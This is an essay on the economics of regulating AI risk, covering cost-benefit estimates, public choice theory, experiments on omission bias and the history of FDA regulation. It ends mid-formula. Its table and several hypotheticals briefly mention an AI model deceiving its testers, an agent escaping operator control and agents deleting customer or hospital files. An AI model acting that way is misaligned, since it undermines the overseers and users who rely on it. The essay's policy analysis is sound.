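In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply official methods to this kind of argument. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. From these estimates, Shulman and Thornley derive a combined risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. That would give an average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times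 the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

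The weakest number is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by saying the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds that fit our evidence, which restates the assumption more than it supports it. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The AI part is easier to justify because it is so small. On their figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

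However, the AI measures Shulman and Thornley list are research funding, not restrictions on developers. Public choice theory would predict that research grants pass more easily, because their benefits are concentrated among the institutions that receive them, while each taxpayer pays a few dollars a year. Shulman and Thornley give selfish Americans a good reason to want more spending on AI safety, but whether self-interest also supports a particular rule depends on what the rule would cost. Winter and Bullock think some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and even a leader who counts only 0.8 per cent of the harm would have reason to adopt those.

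Expensive measures are more likely to require several countries to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would not be worthwhile for the US alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. In his model, the best share of national income to spend, s, satisfies

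s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in the risk from a 1 per cent rise in spending, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1 per cent and v is 180, the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income. Jones regards these as low values. Across 10 million simulations with a range of inputs, the best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, with no weight on future generations. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, the central case justifies spending 15.8 per cent, but nothing at all if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

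In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts some of the inputs. He lists biases that could distort surveys of AI experts, such as overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He also asks whether a country can separate safety spending from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals affect both. For comparison, he puts the share of US spending that goes on limiting climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, although climate trends are more predictable and the catastrophes more concrete.

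The climate figure makes 8 per cent look politically unrealistic, but it is also a difficulty for Tabarrok's argument. Much of the harm from climate change falls on foreigners and later generations, so a government that considered only harm within its own borders and term would spend very little on it. Governments seem to underspend on climate change rather than ignore it.

### Disbelief, short terms and lobbying

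If borders alone can't explain why governments neglect AI catastrophes, the most likely explanations are disbelief in the risk, short terms in office and lobbying. Pandemics are a useful test because, after Covid-19, nobody in Congress could doubt that they kill Americans. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the US $16 trillion. By that estimate, reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Yet the Build Back Better bill originally contained only $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, and legislators removed that money before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022.

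Politicians' short terms explain governments' neglect of severe pandemic risk better than disbelief or national borders do. If such a pandemic comes about once a century, a president with four years left has roughly a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before the next one. Voters also don't notice when a pandemic has been prevented. Lobbying may have contributed, because other groups competing for the same budget were better organised. Shulman and Thornley think campaigners who are willing to make sacrifices for others can overcome these barriers, but they agree that politicians have little incentive to act unprompted.

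Disbelief probably matters more for AI. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) comes from the website of a book arguing that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. It quotes an AI policy adviser's impression in June 2025 that Congress generally did not believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. It also describes policymakers who think the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem. This is second-hand testimony from campaigners, but it is plausible. Such beliefs affect the calculation, because a leader who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent counts an expected loss of $340 billion instead of $34 trillion.

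If governments neglect misalignment risk mainly because politicians don't believe in it, they are likely to start acting as AI systems cause more visible trouble, since evidence can change beliefs. If the main obstacle is short terms in office, politicians are likely to express concern but leave the politically difficult decisions to their successors, even when the evidence convinces them. The Senate's draft bill on unsafe models fits the first explanation slightly better, but sponsoring a draft carries little political risk.

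### Whether firms look further ahead

Government neglect is an argument for leaving misalignment to companies only if companies would neglect it less. The LessWrong user cousin_it asked why, if governments ignore harm beyond their borders and terms, anyone should entrust existential risk to firms that "only care about their own profit in the next quarter". Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at weighing costs across time, because the price of an asset reflects the income people expect from it later. A farmer about to retire has a reason to look after his soil, since exhausted land would sell for less, but a retiring politician lacks that incentive because he has nothing to sell.

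Tabarrok is right about the farmer, and the complaint that firms care only about quarterly profit doesn't fit AI developers very well, since their investors have accepted years of losses in the hope of later profits. But the price of a farm reflects only its owner's gains and losses, so it leaves out the harm from pesticide in a neighbour's well unless the neighbour can make the farmer pay for it.

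A firm also can't lose more than its own value. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, its shareholders stand to lose $10 billion in expectation. That is about 0.03 per cent of the $34 trillion expected loss to Americans. Even the short-sighted leader counts a loss of $6.8 trillion, which is 680 times the shareholders' expected loss. The shareholders would lose the same $1 trillion whether the disaster cost the world $2 trillion or $200 trillion.

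Share prices do even less to discourage developers from risking extinction. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so an investor who thinks one developer is reckless can't protect herself by moving her money to a careful one. The people who run AI companies would also die, which gives them a personal reason for caution, but officials have the same reason.

Asset prices probably work much better for smaller failures. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can leave or sue, and the company's value falls. The company also knows its systems better than a regulator does. Firms may well do better than governments when failures are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for.

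### A model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies what happens when firms bear only part of the damage they cause. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that there won't be one.

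A planner who wants the best for society should switch a sector to the new technology once

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rates g_O and g_N adds up these losses over all future years.

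In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times their output. With the initial probabilities, even the least dangerous sector should switch only if the new technology is more than 25 per cent better than the old. In the most dangerous sector, no improvement would be enough, because the damage grows with the technology's quality. The planner therefore has to wait until the risk looks smaller. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

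Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. When damages are small relative to output, however, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Firms make the same calculation with their own share of the damage in place of δ, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct both problems, while a uniform tax could slow adoption but not change its order. Regulators could also let low-damage sectors adopt freely and make dangerous ones wait until a set date. Acemoglu and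 Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation, provided that regulators know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that the planner is indifferent to risk itself, that damage rises in proportion to capability, and that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with Callander's point that society discovers many of AI's harms through use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if learning requires use, trying the technology early in a few sectors may be better than waiting. They also leave out rules about how people may use the technology, and say that faster adoption could be best if such rules prevent misuse.

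A public choice theorist would object most to the planner, who has no term of office. Suppose instead that a politician sets the policy, has a one-in-four chance of leaving office each year, and ignores everything that happens after she leaves. Her discount rate is then 29 per cent, compared with the planner's 4 per cent. In the most dangerous sector, with the slower growth rate and technologies of equal quality, the loss in the bracket is about 336 times annual output for the planner and 19 times for the politician. For a firm it is about 138 times if private damage is the square root of social damage, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration. The firm is therefore more cautious than the politician, as Tabarrok would expect.

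This reverses the earlier comparison, where the leader counted 680 times as much harm as the firm did, because the square-root assumption makes the firm bear almost half the damage in the most dangerous sector. But a real developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for half of a catastrophe. Firms probably do better than short-sighted governments when they would pay for most of the damage, and worse when the damage far exceeds what they own. A misaligned system that killed millions of people would do far more damage than any company could pay for.

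### Disagreement among people who worry about AI

Kokotajlo supported regulation because he thought unregulated worlds were even worse. Ngo distrusted arguments of this form, and quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should avoid making a mess. If they are right, humanity probably loses anyway, so they should protect the worlds in which they are wrong. Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would forbid surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. The analogy is fair only if the surgeon is competent, and Ngo feared that governments might be incompetent or tyrannical.

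Kokotajlo and Ngo may have had different rules in mind. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal was the reporting rules, but his most ambitious one was to confine research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, to a single United Nations project. Member countries would vote on each major training run. Ngo's objection applies much more to the UN project than to the reporting rules.

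Matthew Barnett, another participant, objected that advanced AI might greatly extend people's lives, so delaying it with burdensome rules could mean that many people now alive die too early. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of people died each year. By his estimate, a one-year pause must reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. This threshold is high because it assumes AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. If AI only halved the death rate, the threshold would be 0.35 points.

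Kokotajlo accepted 0.7 percentage points as the threshold for people who mostly care about those now alive. He guessed that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten points, so the pause would meet Barnett's threshold even if that guess were ten times too high. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent, so he thought hardly any policy could improve the odds by ten points. He considered it plausible that a pause would meet the threshold but was sceptical of the reasons people had given.

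Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a pause would help. They may also differ on values, since Barnett gives special weight to friends and family and thinks unaligned AIs would probably have moral value. Ngo and Kokotajlo disagree more about politics, and better forecasts of what AI systems will do would not settle whether officials would use a licensing power well.

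The probability of an AI catastrophe still affects how much political danger a person should accept. Suppose a strict law would halve that probability but create a separate 5 per cent risk of catastrophe through tyranny or incompetence. Someone who puts the AI risk at 80 per cent should support the law, because it removes about 40 percentage points of risk and adds about 5. For someone who puts the AI risk at 10 per cent, the law removes about 5 points and adds about 5. The two could agree completely about how governments behave and still disagree about the law, which is roughly why Ngo thought people with such different estimates might no longer be natural allies.

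Even people who fear totalitarianism disagree about whether to regulate AI. Rudi C, in the same discussion of Tabarrok's essay, thought human extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state, and expected regulation to hold back private developers while centralised powers continued. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought AGI itself made totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason. Another user, quetzal_rainbow, observed that leaving AI unregulated would not stop governments from doing bad alignment work themselves. Kokotajlo's reporting rules avoid much of this dispute, because publishing what a system can do need not delay its benefits and gives officials little new power to abuse.

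## Experiments on omission bias and what they imply for regulators

Tabarrok expects costly rules against misuse partly because of lobbying and partly because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Psychologists have run experiments on the bias since the 1980s, often by asking students about vaccines, sick patients and sabotaged tennis matches, and many people do show it. Whether it leads to too much regulation depends mainly on what happens under the law when an official does nothing.

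### Vaccines with fatal side effects

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely but might kill some children. Participants marked the highest death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to 9 deaths per 10,000. The average answer was 5.5, so the average participant would have refused a vaccine that killed 6 per 10,000, leaving the child exposed to a flu that killed 10.

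The same people also said when they would support a law requiring vaccination. Their average limit was 5.8, which was not significantly different. In this small group, at least, deciding for a whole state instead of one child did not weaken the bias.

Missing information made people more reluctant to vaccinate. In one version, only 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, and no test could identify them. This did not change the child's overall risk, but the average limit fell to 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when Ritov and Baron added that a chemical in the body caused the susceptibility. AI regulators will nearly always lack some fact that would help settle whether a model is safe, such as who will use it or what it has learned. Waiting may be sensible if it would supply that fact, but otherwise regulators may be more cautious than the risk justifies.

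People were more tolerant of a vaccine that caused no deaths but sometimes failed to prevent the flu, with an average limit of 7.1. By analogy, an official might be more lenient towards an AI system that misses tumours than towards one that sets fatal doses of radiation, even if both led to the same number of deaths.

In another of their experiments, 40 people said how deadly the flu would have to be before they would give a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000. The average answer was 2,584 deaths per 100,000, or 258 times the vaccine's death rate. A few extreme answers could have produced that average, but the contrast with the first experiment suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal.

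Connolly and Reb, the best-known critics of this research, object in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* that, among other things, participants had to balance probabilities instead of simply choosing whether to vaccinate. It is unclear how common the bias is. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their participants did not show it, but in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) they wrote that most people in one vaccine experiment had answered well below 9. They also cited a study in which mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist a real whooping cough vaccine. However, parents who refuse a real vaccine often believe it is more dangerous than the disease, which would explain their refusal without the bias.

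### Harm by speaking and harm by silence

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player due to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that the house salad dressing will make Ivan ill. In some endings he recommends it, and in others he says nothing while Ivan orders it. He wants Ivan to get ill in every ending, but 65 per cent of the students rated his silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one student did the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects a neighbour by either lying to the police or keeping quiet, and 68 per cent thought keeping quiet was less bad.

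John might be less determined to harm Ivan when he stays silent, so Spranca and colleagues ran a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. The bias was less common than in the earlier version, but of 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse.

In the experiment most relevant to regulators, 48 students considered an infection with a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent chance of causing the damage itself. In a second set of cases the two figures were reversed. The students rated treatment and inaction from −100 to 100 in the roles of physician, patient and public health official. Overall, they rated inaction 16 points higher. The gap was 11 points for the physician, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official,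 but the differences between roles were not statistically significant.

Still, the students usually preferred the safer option. They favoured a more dangerous omission in 13 per cent of comparisons and a more dangerous treatment in 2 per cent. One student who preferred the omission explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". An official could reason the same way without thinking that inaction was morally better.

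Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and accident stories with 313 Americans online. Each person saw only one ending of each story, because critics had suggested that the bias might appear only when people compare endings side by side. The bias still appeared, but participants also thought the characters intended more harm when they acted, so part of the difference may reflect beliefs about intention. The study is the only replication listed in the atlas entry for *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, part of FORRT's catalogue of repeated psychology experiments.

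### How large the bias is

To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists divide the difference between two average ratings by the spread of the ratings. One such measure is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M_act − M_omission) / SD

M_act and M_omission are the average ratings of how bad it is to cause the harm by acting and by not acting. SD is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary within each group. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. Without J, the measure is Cohen's d. In Jamison and colleagues' replication, d was about 0.45 for the tennis story and about 0.47 for the accident.

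A meta-analysis published in 2022 combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an omission bias of g = 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If one random person rates the harmful act and another rates the harmful omission, a g of 0.45 means the first person gives the harsher rating about 62 per cent of the time, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. With no bias, the figure would be 50 per cent. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 54 to 71 per cent.

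The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. Some tests suggested that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished, though the effect remained after most corrections for this. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier analysis by Yeung of 21 samples, found g = 0.80, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the statistical method. The bias is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

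### Whether it is a mistake

Ritov and Baron argue that if someone must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population, everyone in that population should want the 5 killed, since this halves their own chance of death. Some philosophers think killing is worse than letting die. Spranca and colleagues reply that arguments for this view rest on intuitions about particular cases, and the experiments call those intuitions into question.

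Ritov and Baron's argument is persuasive for a vaccine, because the same children face the risks of both the disease and the vaccine. It is weaker when a decision moves harm from one group to another. They mention a debate about seeding hurricanes with chemicals to weaken them, which some people opposed even if it would reduce the total damage, because it would hurt different people and the government would be responsible. AI misuse often shifts harm in this way. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice may never have used the software, so an official who hesitates to approve it for her sake is not necessarily biased.

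### Blame as an incentive

An official with no omission bias may also favour inaction, because other people have the bias and will blame her more for acting. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, tested this with small amounts of real money. One player, the taker, could take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the taker instead let a 15-second timer run out, he received 85 cents and the owner got nothing. Letting the timer run out therefore left both players worse off than taking 90 cents.

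Without punishment, 28 per cent of takers let the timer run out, which gave them 85 cents. When a third player could fine the taker up to 30 cents, 51 per cent did. In a second experiment that added an even split as an option, the share rose from 21 to 49 per cent. More takers let the timer run out under threat of punishment because the fines for it were smaller. Third players fined takers an average of 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents but only 14.4 cents for letting the timer run out, which left them with about 69 and 71 cents respectively. When takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing it, the threat of punishment made no significant difference.

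This supports the incentive explanation well, although losing a few cents is very different from losing a career. Unlike the third players, the owners judged the two ways of losing their money about equally wrong. So people who know that a delay has harmed them may be as angry as people harmed by an approval.

People can also be blamed for doing nothing. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) ran games with 580 people in which some players could profit by taking a larger sum from a victim, and others could pay to restore the victim's money. A bystander could propose fines for both groups, subject to the victim's consent. People punished takers more often and more harshly than those who failed to help. Yet in the main experiment, 78 per cent of those who proposed any fines proposed at least one for failing to help.

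The difference in fines was much smaller among people who thought it equally fair to punish acts and omissions. The experiment can't show whether those views caused the behaviour. If they did, a law explicitly requiring regulators to consider the harms of delay might make voters more willing to blame them for delaying.

Everyone in these experiments could see who had lost what. Regulators face a further asymmetry, because the victims of an approval are often easier to identify than the victims of a delay. If an approved system gives a patient fatal advice, her family can name the system and the official who licensed it. But the family of a patient who dies because a better system is still awaiting approval will probably never hear of that system.

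An official who cares only about blame will approve a product if

v_D × D > w × v_A × A

where D is the number of deaths from delay, A is the number of deaths from approval, v_D and v_A are the shares of those deaths that the public traces to the official, and w is how much worse the public considers a death caused by acting.

Suppose an AI system that checks prescriptions would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause 20. Suppose also that the public would blame the official responsible for 80 per cent of the deaths caused by approval, but only 5 per cent of those caused by delay. Even if the public has no omission bias, so that w is 1, she expects blame for 16 deaths if she approves the system and 5 if she doesn't. She therefore refuses, and 80 more people die each year than if she had approved it. The first vaccine experiment implies a w of about 1.8, which raises the expected blame for approval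 from 16 deaths to 29 but doesn't change her decision.

Visibility matters more than bias in this invented example. If patients' groups made 40 of the deaths from delay visible, the official would approve the system even with a w of 1.8. Training her to recognise omission bias would achieve much less, because she has none.

Private companies face a similar incentive. Ritov and Baron point out that American law held vaccine makers liable for harm from their vaccines but not for deciding not to make one. In 1987 the only US manufacturer of a combined vaccine that protected against whooping cough set aside 70 per cent of the price for lawsuits. An AI developer that fears lawsuits could also withhold a useful product, even if no regulator is involved.

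### What counts as acting

Tabarrok applies omission bias to regulators by assuming that permitting a product is an act and refusing it is an omission. This is true where a product needs a licence, as with new drugs. Where products are legal unless an official bans them, the ban is the act, so the same bias favours leaving them legal.

This reasoning requires people to prefer inaction itself, even when inaction brings change. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, tested this with stories in which doing nothing led to change and keeping things the same required action. In one story, an adviser asks two investors whether they object to a switch of shares. Frank says nothing and ends up with new shares, while Henry objects and keeps his old ones. Both would have earned $1,200 more with the other shares. Across five such stories, 14 of 20 people usually expected the person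 who had acted to keep things the same to feel worse, and 4 usually expected the opposite.

In a second experiment, 50 people chose between options such as insurance policies. When their choices changed depending on which option required action, 72 per cent of the differences favoured inaction. When their choices changed depending on which option was the existing one, only 51 per cent of the differences favoured the existing option, about what chance would produce.

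The table applies these results to AI. Its predictions are a derivation from the experiments, not a finding, and the examples are invented.

| Legal default | The official's act | What the bias favours | Misuse example | Misalignment example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden without a licence | Approving | Refusal | A biology assistant stays off the market because a few users might make poisons | An AI agent stays off the market because it might escape its operator's control |
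| Allowed unless banned | Banning | Permission | A voice-cloning app stays on sale despite many frauds | A developer keeps using a model that has deceived its testers |

Much current AI law belongs in the second row. California, for example, does not require a model to meet a safety standard before release. Under the Senate's draft bill, an official would have to act to block an unsafe model, and one who blocked a harmless model would face angry customers and a very rich company. Omission bias therefore gives Tabarrok little reason to expect officials to be too cautious under such laws. His argument applies best where AI enters a field that already requires licences, such as medicine.

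Passing a licensing law is also an act, so omission bias should make legislators reluctant to create a licensing system, as well as making the officials who run it reluctant to grant licences. Tabarrok's prediction about refusals therefore applies only if something else, perhaps lobbying or a disaster, leads legislators to pass the law.

Where a licence is necessary, the kind of risk may also affect officials' decisions. In another of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, 9 of 27 people thought it worse to push a neighbour's car downhill than to move a rock that was stopping a car with faulty brakes. In the second case, people could blame the brakes. Similarly, the public can blame a criminal who misuses a model, but has no such culprit when a model is misaligned. Officials might therefore be more afraid of approving a model that turns out to be misaligned than one that a criminal misuses.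 The evidence is thin, since a follow-up found no significant effect from the presence of another cause alone.

Caution about misalignment could offset some of the neglect caused by national borders and short terms in office. The leader who counted 0.8 per cent of the expected harm would count about 1.5 per cent if she gave harm from her own approvals a weight of 1.8. This is still very little, and the bias would work in the other direction if AI systems were permitted by default.

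Baron and Ritov found in 1994 that people have some preference for the status quo, separate from their preference for inaction. The two preferences conflict when a new AI product is legal by default, because doing nothing lets the product change the status quo. Once millions of people use it, both preferences favour leaving it alone. This makes late regulation harder for officials, as does the industry's growing political power, which Callander describes.

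Legislators can reduce the bias by removing the option of doing nothing. One method is a sunset clause, under which a rule or licence expires unless someone renews it. In their 1992 paper, Ritov and Baron thought such clauses might overcorrect, and suggested requiring a decision either way. For AI, that could mean a deadline by which an agency must approve or reject a model and publish the expected harm from each choice. Unless the agency feared blame for delay as much as blame for approval, it would meet the deadline by rejecting more models.

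### Experiments with officials

Students may be poor stand-ins for regulators. *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments in which people distinguished less between acts and omissions when the person they were judging had a high-responsibility role. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias. But the roles in Haidt and Baron's stories were relationships such as friend and superior, and in Spranca and colleagues' medical experiment the gap between judgments of acts and omissions was, if anything, largest for the public health official.

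Szkudlarek (2025), in *Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation*, tested 264 officials at Poland's telecommunications and energy regulators and 102 other people. When they chose between a certain benefit for consumers and an even chance of double the benefit or nothing, 79 per cent of the telecommunications officials, 85 per cent of the energy officials and 70 per cent of the others took the certain benefit. When they chose between a certain loss and an even chance of double the loss or none, about three quarters of both groups of officials gambled.

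These officials' choices suggest that an AI regulator might refuse to gamble for larger benefits but take a considerable risk to avoid what looks like a certain loss, such as falling behind China. Szkudlarek also found a preference for the status quo, but he does not list omission bias among the effects. None of these experiments tested legislators or involved AI policy, so applying omission bias to AI regulators means extrapolating from other people and other decisions.

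### Pressure to act after something goes wrong

Voters do not always prefer inaction. Olsen (2017), in *Responding to problems*, ran two experiments with a representative sample of 2,007 Danes, who judged policymakers facing a problem. They rated those who acted above those who did nothing, whether or not the outcome was good. Omission bias predicts the opposite, and the result is more relevant to politics than the tennis story because it concerns policymakers.

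The most likely explanation is that people expect governments to respond once they recognise a problem. In the vaccine experiments the action itself killed children, whereas a new policy usually looks like an attempt to help. If so, a disaster would change an official's incentives under a permissive default. Banning a popular AI product would look like needless interference before the disaster, but leaving it on sale afterwards would look like negligence.

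Olsen's result also suggests that officials would get some credit for a ban even if it failed, so they have little reason to find out whether it would work. This supports Tabarrok's prediction of costly rules better than omission bias does, at least for products already on the market. It also implies that there will be too little regulation before a disaster and hasty regulation after it.

Governments could correct some of these mistakes when regulating misuse, because frauds and cyberattacks happen often enough to show whether a rule is helping. Mistakes about misalignment are harder to correct, because the worst disaster might leave nobody to change the rules. Smaller accidents could prompt earlier action, but the most visible accident may have little to do with the greatest danger. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records, a government might ban agents from hospitals but do nothing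 about the training of more powerful models.

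## What happened with drugs, nuclear power, environmental review and data privacy

The US drug law of 1962 fits the pattern of delay and then haste that Olsen's experiments suggest. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings in 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value, but Congress acted only after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

### New drugs after 1962

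Under the old law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it. The 1962 law removed the deadline, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the US, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, held it up under the old law. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think the new law would not have stopped it. But the new law's rules on trials did address a real failure. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide as an experimental drug from doctors who had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental, and ten of their babies had deformities.

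Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs the country would have had without the law. This is the same Sam Peltzman who later modelled how officials set prices. He assumed that

n = a + bX + cP − kN

where n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P measure earlier sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors, and N is the number of drugs already developed. He estimated a, b, c and k from the years 1948 to 1962, and the equation explained 80 per cent of the variation in those years. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was 16.

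Peltzman's equation has four unknowns, which is a lot to estimate from fifteen years of data. The number of new drugs had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so more than half of his estimated loss of 25 drugs a year is a recovery that the equation predicted but that never happened. His comparison with Britain doesn't depend on the equation and supports the same conclusion. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

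Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned that the drugs did not work, and he found little sign of this. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information and about $50 million in weaker competition. The net loss of $250–350 million was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. Mulligan (2021) adds in *Peltzman Revisited* that drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it.

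FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. Peltzman replied that their list was subjective, and that an unpublished version of it did show a change. The senators mostly objected to his use of sales to measure a drug's value. This was fair, because doctors choose drugs but don't pay for them or take them. His estimate also leaves out safety. In separate work he concluded that the law had so far brought no significant safety benefits, but Seidman describes that analysis as highly speculative.

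The law may have reduced innovation partly through patents. Companies patented a drug when they discovered it, so long trials used up part of the patent's term. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat 2025) gives the example of trials that finish five years into a 17-year patent, leaving the company 12 years. Congress restored some of this time in 1984 while keeping the requirement for proof, so some of the damage came from a flaw that legislators could fix.

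The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938, and those that failed had to leave the market. It then created a shorter approval process for copies of the drugs that passed, and the generic drug industry grew out of this. Generics saved American buyers $445 billion in 2023, a benefit Peltzman could not have foreseen. But those savings are due mostly to the shorter process, and to the 1984 law that extended it to newer drugs, rather than to the standard itself.

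The FDA was slow to approve even generic drugs. Mulligan found that it approved 1,754 of them in the two years after a new commissioner made competition a priority in 2017, up from 1,286 in the previous two. Drug prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by 1.5 per cent after rising by 3.7 per cent. But prices fell even faster in the next two years, when approvals slowed, so the new policy can't be the whole explanation.

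The history of the FDA also provides evidence about real officials, which the laboratory experiments on blame lacked. Commissioner Schmidt said in the 1970s that the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new heart drugs. Seidman's sources at the agency blamed one very suspicious official who could block them.

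The FDA did correct this mistake. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the US and Britain and identified ones that American patients were missing. FDA managers had dismissed Peltzman's economics but took Wardell's list seriously, and by 1974 Wardell told senators that the agency had improved markedly. Naming the missing drugs showed how delay harmed patients, which probably persuaded the agency more than any argument about incentives.

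### How strict approval should be

The FDA usually approves a drug only if a useless one would have had no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so well in the trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tested whether this threshold makes sense for different diseases. Leaving out harm during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is

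½ × α × c₁ + ½ × β × c₂

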